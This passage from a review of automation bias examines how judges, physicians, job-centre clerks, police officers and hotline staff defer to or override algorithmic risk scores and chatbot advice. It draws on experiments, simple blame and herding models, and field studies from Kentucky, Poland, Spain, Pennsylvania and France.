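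Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report related evidence about judges deciding without machine advice. Experiments and court data both suggest that ideology can distort how judges weigh evidence and precedent. A judge with a settled view can accept a risk score or explain it away, as with any other evidence.

### Chatbots

A chatbot gives reasons for its answer, while scores and marks on a scan come with few. A chatbot's mistakes also tend to be plausible falsehoods that a reader cannot spot at a glance.

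*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, more than 1,300 people worked on reasoning puzzles that often lead people to a quick wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The pattern weakened under some conditions but persisted under time pressure and when participants earned money for right answers.

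Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. In his judgement, the evidence that reliance on AI harms diagnosis comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Besides misleading trained doctors, a chatbot can fail to help them even when it is right. In a randomised trial described in the same review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning on written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have dismissed answers that were better than their own, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

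### What makes people go along

Experiments on monitoring tasks have produced signs of three ways that people come to accept a wrong instruction from a machine, each of which needs a different explanation. They may not look at the evidence against the instruction, they may look and decide that the machine must be right, or they may look directly at a gauge that contradicts it and fail to take in the reading.

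Saving effort as an explanation fits people who never look, but it fits the flight students less well. Those with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, reported trying just as hard and steered no better. If watching the gauges less saved them any effort, they didn't notice it or put it into steering. Their sense that the gauges had become the aid's job describes their behaviour better than laziness does.

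Anchoring also affects people who examine the case themselves. Their estimates shift towards the first figure they see, even when it is arbitrary, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which this happened to professional judges. Anchoring could explain why radiologists drifted towards a higher BI-RADS grade after seeing one, but so could simple trust in the system. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to show some radiologists a grade that they knew to be meaningless.

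People also trust a machine more as its record of correct answers grows. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and the flight students' aid was right far more often than not. Such growing trust would account for the higher error rates that researchers have found with constantly accurate automation. But a failure changes behaviour more than a run of successes does. This helps explain how people can show both deference and aversion, because the same person may rely on a tool too much until she catches it in a mistake and too little afterwards. An official who rarely sees her tool make a mistake may rely on it too much for years.

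Time pressure and difficulty of checking usually come together. In the aircraft experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more hidden features, so the result does not show which of the two mattered. People can defer without either. The flight students could check an instruction by looking at another part of the screen, and they still followed nearly two thirds of the wrong instructions.

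Low confidence in one's own ability is the explanation with the most consistent support. The least confident radiologists were the most easily misled, and people who had done badly in practice rounds changed their answers most. Low confidence is often justified, as it was for participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study who were poor at the identification task. Among them, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, the new answer was right about half the time for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70 percent of the time for those with the most. Doubt seems to make people receptive to both good and bad advice, and they need something else to tell the two apart.

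### Why the results conflict, and what carries over to an office

The results differ partly because the experiments counted different things and partly because they presented the advice in different ways. The comparison below covers four of them, including the hotel-review test by Schemmer and colleagues.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | When people saw it | Response to wrong advice |
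|---|---|---|---|
| **Skitka, students** | About 6% | Before they acted | Followed 65% of it |
| **Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists** | 30% | While they decided | Graded 20% to 46% of images correctly |
| **Schemmer and colleagues, online participants** | 50% | After a first answer | Gave up a right answer in 28% of cases |
| **Kahn and colleagues, public and cadets** | About 50% | After a first answer | Followed it in 18% and 8% of trials |

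People followed wrong advice most often in the experiments where it was rare and where they saw it before committing to an answer. The tasks and participants also differed, so these four experiments cannot show which feature matters most. Both features are normal in offices, because a usable tool is right about most files and an official generally sees the score as soon as she opens one. The low rates of following wrong advice among cadets and online participants may therefore be a poor guide to how officials behave.

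Other differences suggest that people defer less at work than in experiments. An official may have twenty minutes for a file, while the cadets had seconds, and she knows her field. Wrong suggestions were also much more frequent in the mammography experiment than a hospital would tolerate. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. If they had accepted every doubtful mark, false alarms would probably have risen. The trial is compatible with the mammography experiment, where the errors were planted, because a radiologist can be badly misled by a wrong suggestion and still do better overall if wrong suggestions are rare.

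Risk assessment in the courts is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Much of the laboratory research recruits members of the public online and gives them short descriptions that contain only relevant facts, always in the same form. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a real judge also has police reports, victim statements and the defendant's demeanour, some of it informative and some of it noise. This extra information could make a simple risk score more attractive, or it could give the judge more grounds for departing from it. Some experiments also told participants immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges never find out that quickly, and when they jail a defendant they never learn whether he would have offended if released.

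Most of the experiments also lasted an hour or less. Offices use a tool for years, which gives staff time to discover its weaknesses or to lose the skill they need to find them. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This design cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the doctors' skill did decline, they had become less able to catch growths that the AI missed, and a single laboratory session would not have shown this.

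The participants also had little to lose by disagreeing. A cadet who kept his own answer did not have to justify it in writing or defend it to a superior if the aircraft turned out to be hostile. An official who overrides a fraud score may have to do both.

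## Do blame and herding make deference the safe choice?

An official who doubts a recommendation may still follow it to protect herself from blame. Suppose a fraud score comes with a proposal to suspend payment, and she thinks the proposal is probably wrong. If she signs and the claimant later proves his entitlement, she can point to the score and to colleagues who would have signed too. If she overrides the proposal and he turns out to be a fraudster, anyone who opens the file will see that she had a warning and ignored it.

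### The blame threshold

Her choice depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, F the blame she expects for following wrong advice, O the blame she expects for overriding right advice, and c the extra effort of an override. Following the advice costs her pF on average, and overriding it costs (1 − p)O + c. She is better off overriding only if pF > (1 − p)O + c. Collecting the terms in p gives p(F + O) > O + c, and so

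**p > (O + c) / (F + O)**

| Blame for following wrong advice (F) | Blame for overriding right advice (O) | Effort of overriding (c) | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If overriding right advice brings the same blame as following wrong advice, and overriding takes no extra effort, she overrides whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If overriding right advice brings four times the blame and overriding also takes some effort, she must be more than 90 percent sure that the advice is wrong. That is hard to reach when the tool is usually right. If it errs in 5 percent of files, she starts with odds of 19 to 1 that it is right. To reach the 50 percent threshold, she needs evidence 19 times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong as when it is right, and to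 reach 90 percent, the evidence must be 171 times as likely.

If c is greater than F, the threshold rises above 1, and she signs even when she is certain the advice is wrong. In the last row, by contrast, an official who fears blame mainly for blind reliance overrides advice that she thinks is 75 percent likely to be right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a benefits scandal had made Dutch civil servants more cautious, which would fit that case. The same self-interest can therefore produce either uncritical adherence or algorithm aversion, depending on which mistake the office punishes.

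McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop this idea further. Economists usually treat advice as information that changes what people believe. McLaughlin and Spiess add that it can also change what people fear, because a mistake made against advice hurts more than the same mistake made without any. Suppose a judge considers jailing a harmless defendant and releasing one who reoffends equally bad, at one unit each. Without that fear, she releases anyone whose risk she puts at 50 percent or less. If the tool recommends jail, and a bad release against that advice would be three units worse for her, her cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 3), or 20 percent. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 30 percent, though she would have released him on the same evidence without the fear.

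The fear has little effect on a judge who is sure of the answer, since she doesn't expect to be wrong. It matters most in doubtful cases, where it makes her decision depend less on what only she knows, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can therefore lead to worse decisions than no recommendation.

They trace the extra loss partly to ordinary loss aversion and partly to institutions. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice, which is easier if she followed the tool. A manager can more easily defend a bad hire if the software rated the candidate highly. Blame also depends on the kind of mistake. If a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, everybody can see it, while a needless jailing stays hidden. The judge therefore has more to fear from overriding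 a recommendation to jail than one to release.

### Bail in Kentucky

Some of the most direct field evidence on this point comes from Kentucky's courts, which Albright (2025) studied in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges there already had a risk score from 0 to 24 for each defendant. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and anything higher as high (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides*). In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

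Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent relative to high-risk cases, which received no such advice. The policy also required judges to consider the scores, so some of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the scores in about 80 percent of cases before the policy. After adjustment for this, the advice itself accounts for a rise of 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for people on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, even though judges could learn nothing new about them from the score.

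Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the advice can share the blame with those who designed it. In the formula, this means the advice reduced F. A judge who fears a bad release four times as much as a needless demand for bail will demand bail whenever the risk is above 20 percent. If the advice halves that fear, the cut-off rises to 33 percent.

The study did not measure what the judges feared, and some may have followed the advice because they took it for official policy. But the results are hard to explain if advice works only by improving predictions. A 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright cites, supports this conclusion. When someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, the mistake still shifted the judge's sentence, although it contained no information about the offender. The Kentucky judges' deference may still have done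 some good. If they had been demanding bail mainly to protect themselves, the advice moved them closer to the decisions they would have made without that worry.

### Written reasons, workload and targets

An office can raise the threshold without mentioning blame by requiring officials to justify overrides in writing while letting them agree with a click. If blame is equal and writing the note adds 0.5 to c, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

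One remedy is to require reasons for agreeing with the algorithm as well as for overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that offices document both. Simoncini goes further and would treat a decision as resting on the algorithm alone unless the person who made it can at least give her own reasons for agreeing or explain the logic used. If documenting agreement takes as much work as documenting disagreement, c falls to zero. But officials may paste the same sentence into every agreement, and then overriding still takes more work. Equal paperwork also does little to offset unequal blame. With O at 4 and F at 1, it lowers the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.8.

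Making people justify overrides has some advantages. A good written explanation may protect an official if her decision turns out badly, in which case the note lowers O while it raises c. The requirement may also discourage careless overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. An office with similar results might reasonably want overriding to take some effort. But paperwork deters busy officials as well as unsure ones, so it will also stop some who have spotted a real error.

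The formula assumes that the official already has a view about whether the advice is wrong. Forming one takes work too, and she has to do that work even if she ends up agreeing. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this choice. A person earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort λ if she solves the case herself. She accepts the machine's answer without doing so whenever

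P(machine right) ≥ P(person right) − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The official will then accept the machine's answer even if she would be right 85 percent of the time and the machine only 76 percent, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort to her. She already knows both figures, so more training or a better explanation of the tool would not change her decision. Higher stakes would, because they increase γ + β, but only if she bears them herself. A wrongful suspension may be a disaster for the claimant but have almost no consequences for the official.

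Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help and a five-minute limit. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 for getting it right without accepting the AI's answer. This flat bonus encouraged people to pursue the extra money even when it made them less accurate. A third group also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but its bonus for independent work was 6 pence and applied only where the AI's confidence was low. This group relied on the AI less when it was wrong, and their results improved. Paying people to disagree is therefore not enough, and the bonus has to apply to cases where their judgement can improve the result. The experiment does not show what a heavier caseload does, and labelling pictures for pennies is very different from working in a benefits office.

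Targets can have a similar effect to low pay for checking. Imagine an official who must close 40 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. If an override takes an extra 36 minutes for the note and a supervisor's signature, each one puts her three files behind. She will be more reluctant to override late in the day, although the claimants in those files are no less likely to be right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises employers to keep workloads low enough for deliberation and, where they measure staff by output, to ensure that overriding does not harm anyone's career.

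A formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of job recruiters, predicts that people put in less effort as the AI improves, so that a very good algorithm can produce worse joint human-AI results than a mediocre one.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the organisation using a system controls many of the motivational and organisational causes of automation bias, but the organisation may not want to remove them. In an opinion article, Latsis (2020) warns that public and private bodies may adopt AI to insulate themselves from blame. He offers no data, but the incentive is plausible. An agency that can blame the software for a mistake has little reason to punish staff for following it, which keeps F low for staff as well.

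### Following others to protect a reputation

Apart from blame for the outcome, officials also worry about what a decision suggests about their ability. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses this concern to explain why investment managers copy one another and ignore their own valuable information. Economists call this reputational herding. It wastes information but can be rational for someone whose career depends on looking competent.

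*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of lecture slides, explains the central assumption of Scharfstein and Stein's model. Able managers all see part of the same truth, so they tend to agree, while poor ones see unrelated noise. A manager who stands apart therefore looks like a poor one, and a manager who fails along with everyone else shares the blame. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the original paper, showed that herding in the model hardly ever depends on this assumption, so reputation can push people to conform under broader conditions than Scharfstein and Stein had thought.

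The same reasoning applies when the other "expert" is a machine. Suppose that able officials independently reach the tool's answer in 90 percent of files and poor ones in 60 percent, and that a supervisor thinks a new official is equally likely to be either. If the official agrees with the tool in the first file, the supervisor should raise the chance that she is able from 50 to 60 percent. If the official disagrees, the supervisor should lower it to 20 percent. The supervisor is reasoning correctly, but this gives the official a strong incentive to hide her doubts. Once all the staff do this, the supervisor learns nothing about anyone's ability from agreement, but a lone dissenter still stands out. A supervisor who later finds out which decisions were right can judge staff on their accuracy instead, so this pressure should be strongest where feedback is slow or missing, as it often is in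 courts.

### Information cascades

People can also herd without fearing for their reputation. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model in which people sensibly learn from those who decided before them, and the group still goes wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch separately published a similar model that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, and named the process an informational cascade. A cascade begins when others' choices make it best for a person to follow them whatever her own information suggests.

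Suppose judges rule one after another on whether a new type of claim is valid. At first, both answers are equally likely, and each judge's own reading of the evidence is right two times in three. Each judge sees the earlier rulings but not the reasons for them. If those rulings and her own reading together favor neither answer, she follows her own reading.

The first two judges read the evidence in the claimant's favour and rule that way. The third reads it the other way, but she can infer the first two judges' readings from their rulings. The readings favour the claim two to one, so she allows it. The fourth judge knows that the third would have allowed the claim regardless of her own reading, so she learns nothing from the third ruling. She therefore also allows the claim whatever her own reading, as does every judge after her. After fifty identical rulings, a judge who consults predictive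 software sees a unanimous court, but only the first two rulings reflect an independent reading of the evidence.

In this example, the judges settle on the wrong answer one time in five. If a hundred of them had each decided alone, the majority would almost always have been right. Each judge has made the best use of what she could see, and none has been lazy or timid.

Bikhchandani and colleagues used cascades to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile. Suppose a later judge has evidence that is right nine times in ten and points against the claim. Her evidence outweighs the two original readings, so she rejects the claim, and judges who know how good her evidence was will follow her. Published reasons can also prevent a cascade, because the third judge could write that she had doubts and was deferring to her colleagues. Software that displays only the percentage of claims allowed removes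 this protection.

Uniform decisions do not prove that a cascade has occurred. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2015) notes that researchers had long looked for clusters of similar trades and interpreted them as herding. Fifty judges may agree because the statute is clear. To tell whether they followed one another, we would need to know how each would have ruled without seeing the others' decisions.

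Cascades also depend on how much a decision reveals. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, reports that they rarely occur in asset markets where prices adjust continuously and traders can choose exactly how much to invest. Similarly, an award of damages can reflect doubts that a yes-or-no ruling would hide, because a judge who half agrees with her colleagues can choose a figure between theirs and her own. A complete cascade is therefore less likely with damages, but the awards may still converge.

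### Convergence on the average

Barbaro and Meneceur's warning, that courts might simply award the average of earlier damages, can be turned into a simple model. Suppose software shows each judge the mean award for a type of injury, and each moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

new award = (1 − w) × own view + w × displayed mean

If the new awards become the judges' starting views in the next round, the gap between the highest and lowest awards is multiplied by (1 − w) each time, while the mean stays the same. The table illustrates this for w = 0.5, with awards in thousands of euros.

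| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| **After one round** | 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| **After two rounds** | 17.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 5 | 20 |

If the right award for the injury is 20, the judges get steadily closer to it. If the right award is 28, the mean starts and stays 8 too low, and judge C goes from 2 away to 5.5 away. Even so, the judges' average error falls from about 9.3 to 8, because judge A improves by more than judge C gets worse. For identical injuries, convergence need not make awards less accurate overall, but it gradually removes the high awards that might have prompted an appeal court to ask whether the usual figure was too low.

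Convergence does more damage when the cases differ. If the three claimants have injuries that deserve 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 euros, the starting awards are all correct, but after two rounds the most badly injured claimant gets 7,500 euros too little. The software would have to group similar injuries very carefully to avoid this.

Real courts would not follow the model exactly. Judges differ in how far they move, and appeals, new statutes and inflation shift the mean. The spread also narrows more slowly when w is smaller. If w is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the spread takes about seven rounds to halve, which leaves more time for somebody to notice a mistake.

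### Equal treatment and independent judgement

How much a court system loses when its judges converge depends on why they disagreed. If two judges give different awards for the same injury because one is habitually generous, the difference is unfair to the litigants and carries no useful information. Angelova and colleagues' finding about random overrides suggests that much of the disagreement with the bail algorithm was of this kind. But if the judges disagree because each has noticed something the other missed, the system loses information when they converge.

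Following a tool can make each judge on a panel more accurate but the panel as a whole less accurate. Suppose three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right about 78 percent of the time. If all three instead follow a tool that is right 75 percent of the time, the panel is also right only 75 percent of the time, because the judges now make the same mistakes. An appeal court that uses the same tool may repeat the error it should correct. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice led people to coordinate too much. The group lost knowledge that only some members had, and its combined judgement got worse.

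Equal treatment is a benefit to weigh against this, but a shared tool does not guarantee it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed risk assessments that reformers had hoped would standardise their decisions. It also found that the reforms hardly changed how many people went to jail. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns whether judges demanded bail.

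Uneven deference can also create new inequalities. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in release before trial. According to slides for an earlier version of Albright's study, judges overrode the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, which could be one reason for the increase.

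## What happens in courts and public offices that use these tools?

Polish job-centre clerks almost never changed the category a computer gave an unemployed person. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania rejected a third of their tool's strongest recommendations, and judges at a French appeal court tried their new software a few times, then stopped using it. All of them were deciding real cases, with more time, more information and more at stake than the participants in most experiments.

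### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the help that person could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person and picked answers from fixed lists, and an algorithm used the answers to calculate a score and assign a profile. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Profile I covered 2 percent of the unemployed, profile II 65 percent and profile III 33 percent. Being placed in profile III reduced a person's chances of getting help, AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that officials presented profiling as technical and scientific, which hid a change in the rights of the unemployed and served to justify keeping the rules secret.

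Clerks could change a profile, but the figure usually quoted is that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Nationwide rubber-stamping would explain this, but HIIG also reports that the rules made a category difficult to change, so some clerks may have disagreed with a profile and left it alone. Clerks also supplied the algorithm's input. If a clerk thought that a man needed training and expected his answers to put him in profile III, she could choose a different answer from the list before the computer calculated his profile, and this correction would not be counted as an override.

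The job centres also had little faith in the system. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. Individual clerks may have disagreed with their offices, but these figures suggest that many went along with a tool they did not believe in. This fits Simoncini's argument about convenience better than the idea that people defer because they overrate machines. *How context matters* (2025), a study of how Polish clerks supervised the algorithm, also looks beyond the limits of human attention to policy, organisation, professional standards and the technology itself.

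The tool's accuracy probably doesn't explain so much agreement. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and misconceived the main variable. They had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. Some of the profiles must therefore have deserved a challenge, although the badly defined main variable makes it hard to say which ones.

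Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile. Appeals would have alerted clerks to mistakes they were not hearing about. The government instead decided to scrap the system by the end of 2019.

### Domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in about 95 percent of cases.

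Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 95 percent agreement rate includes any cases in which they thought the level was too high. Suppose the system sets the level too low in 5 percent of cases and too high in 10 percent. An officer who spotted every error could correct only the levels that were too low, so she would agree with the system 95 percent of the time while thinking it wrong in 15 percent of cases. The rule is defensible, because underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it takes up police time. But it makes the agreement rate a poor measure of scrutiny. It would be more useful to check whether the files of women who were attacked after a low rating already contained warnings that the officer could have acted on.

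### A faulty score in Pennsylvania

The best field evidence on whether officials notice wrong advice comes from an accident in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016, the county began giving a risk score for most calls to its child-protection hotline staff, who decide whether to send someone to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and used county records to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. If the removal score reached 18 for any child in the family, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

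A fault in the system made some database queries wrongly return zeros. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out which scores the staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen and the decisions. They studied 11,802 cases from 2015 to 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate. An experiment would have been unethical because it would have involved showing staff false scores about children at risk.

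The staff did use the tool. The county investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after introducing it, but it chose different calls to investigate. Among calls whose correctly calculated score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff were also good at avoiding omission errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

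The results for commission errors are less impressive. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases with a mandatory label and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake, so they rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels and roughly a third of the correct ones. Assuming that an investigation was right whenever the label was correct, overriding labels at these rates would reduce errors only if more than about two in five were mistaken. Below the top scores, staff also showed no strong tendency to discount scores that were too high.

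But a correct label did not always mean that an investigation was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the county never expected its staff to follow the score every time. Staff also had to consider what the caller had said, whether someone had recently investigated the family and how many investigators were free, so a worker who thought the score was accurate could still have a good reason not to send anyone.

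Whether the overrides helped depends on what the investigators found. Among the investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 percent of the rest. The call workers had therefore picked out families that their colleagues also thought needed help. Investigations in general became more productive after the tool arrived:

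| Result of the investigation | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **New case opened** | 18% | 21% |
| **Linked to a case already open** | 19% | 23% |
| **No services** | 63% | 56% |

This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the change, and the decision to open a case is another official's judgement. The comparison also leaves out the children whose calls nobody investigated.

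De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether the tool had widened disparities, as risk scores have in some American courts. The share of calls investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the decision to investigate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

They suggest that the results were good partly because staff could still hear the call and search the original records, which contained the correct information even when the score was wrong, and partly because staff had learned the job before the score existed. The tool displayed only a number, without the data behind it. Showing the data might have helped someone discover the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

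The staff seem to have corrected many of the wrong scores without ever finding out that the system was broken. To do this, they only had to form a view from the call and the records and give it enough weight. Someone who joined after 2016 and had always worked with the score might find this harder, but De-Arteaga and colleagues say they cannot settle the question with their data.

### American judges and risk scores

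Judges in the United States also depart from risk scores often, but with less benefit. Nine in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm, so banning overrides would prevent good decisions as well as bad ones.

Some overrides that look like errors serve a purpose the score doesn't reflect. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Once judges had the scores, they gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raises the score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason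 for leniency because young people are less to blame, so a judge who gives a high-scoring 19-year-old a short sentence may fully agree with the prediction.

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether a judge received a risk assessment before ruling on bail. Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that the assessment made little difference to the decisions overall. In a later analysis of the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. They also found that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found for most judges. The courts, tools and methods differed, so a finding that judges in one place should override the algorithm less often may not apply in another.

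Judges' responses to a wrong recommendation may also depend on whether it is too lenient or too harsh. Albright cites a Maryland study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in that study were more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation for a violent offence if it was too lenient, and tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh. Fear of blame does not easily explain this, since it should make judges more nervous about leniency.

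Disparities can also widen when some judges follow a tool more than others, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants grew partly because judges in whiter counties complied more with the recommendations.

In some courts, the scores play little part in decisions. Angèle Christin, a sociologist who observed American courts, found that judges did not consistently use programs such as COMPAS even when they had them, and that when they did, it was not necessarily while making a decision.

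### The French appeal-court trial

The debate about the moutonnier effect began in France, where two appeal courts let volunteers use a program in 2017 that searched past civil rulings and displayed the results as statistics. This was apparently the trial at Douai and Rennes that Predictice describes. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) studied one of the two courts in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*. They interviewed four judges, about half of those who took part, and the man who ran the project for the software company.

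The trial began badly. One judge greeted the project leader by saying that the nightmare had arrived. Many of the judges' computers were too old to display the program properly, and visitors from other courts couldn't connect to the wifi. The project leader had expected the judges to try out cases together, as his commercial clients did, but they worked alone, as judges in France usually do.

All four judges tried the program occasionally over about three months and lost interest. They complained that it returned too many irrelevant rulings and did not let them search by the criteria they wanted. They did not conform to other judges' rulings, but they had hardly used the program. A trial of weak software by a few volunteers cannot show what judges would do with a good program they used every day.

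The interviews are more revealing about how judges worked before the software came. The usual picture of predictive justice has a judge alone with the statute book until a machine interrupts. These judges already had several aids, most of which judges had made themselves:

- **Templates** for writing judgments in simple, repetitive disputes, such as those about consumer credit or rent.
- **A spreadsheet** that gave compensation for unfair dismissal according to the employee's age and length of service. One judge in the employment division had created it, and colleagues had reworked it to make their awards reasonably consistent.
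- **A national reference table** for bodily injury, which a group of judges from several courts had drawn up and which France's national school for judges now teaches.

One judge told Licoppe and Dumoulin that courts had used such scales for years because they knew they needed some consistency, and had not waited for a software company to provide it. So judges had already begun, by choice, much of the convergence that critics expect algorithms to cause.

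Around 2008 to 2010, some presidents of appeal courts objected to releasing the injury table to lawyers. They feared that judges would become locked into the table and that people would criticise them for not applying it. Garapon and Lassègue later raised a very similar concern about software, but the presidents were worried about a document. The table is now on the internet, mainly because people who can predict an award are more likely to settle out of court. Publication may also help victims, since one judge said that insurers tended to offer them less than the courts would award.

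Judges guarded their independence even over trivial matters. One who had written a set of templates recalled how indignant judges were when the ministry tried to standardise vocabulary, including the word for a car. Some of her colleagues objected to a fixed order of paragraphs. Yet the same judges wanted similar victims to receive similar sums, and worried about the "lazy judge" who would follow the table instead of making the decision.

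The strongest sign of a moutonnier effect was that several judges first used the program to check whether their own past decisions were above or below the average. One looked up a colleague's figures, nudged her and said she had been right to call her below average. Nobody had asked the judges to match the average, and there is no evidence that anyone changed an award as a result. But pressure to conform could begin this way, because a judge who had never thought of herself as severe or generous can now see herself classed as one or the other. One judge thought that colleagues in the lower courts, who deal with many kinds of dispute, might find such pressure harder to resist than specialists on appeal.

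### Divorce payments and injury awards

A later French trial used better software for a harder task. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025) report in *Droit et intelligence artificielle* on six family judges who had access to JurisData Analytics for two to three months. The program finds appeal rulings by criteria such as income and length of marriage. The judges could use it to set compensatory payments, which one spouse pays the other after a divorce to make up for a gap in living standards.

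The law lists the factors a judge should consider but does not set their weights, and the judges admitted that their methods were rough. One used half the length of the marriage as a multiplier and said there was no reason for choosing half. He added that everyone guessed, and that he might award 28,000 euros on Monday and 15,000 on Tuesday for the same case. Knowing what others awarded could help these judges.

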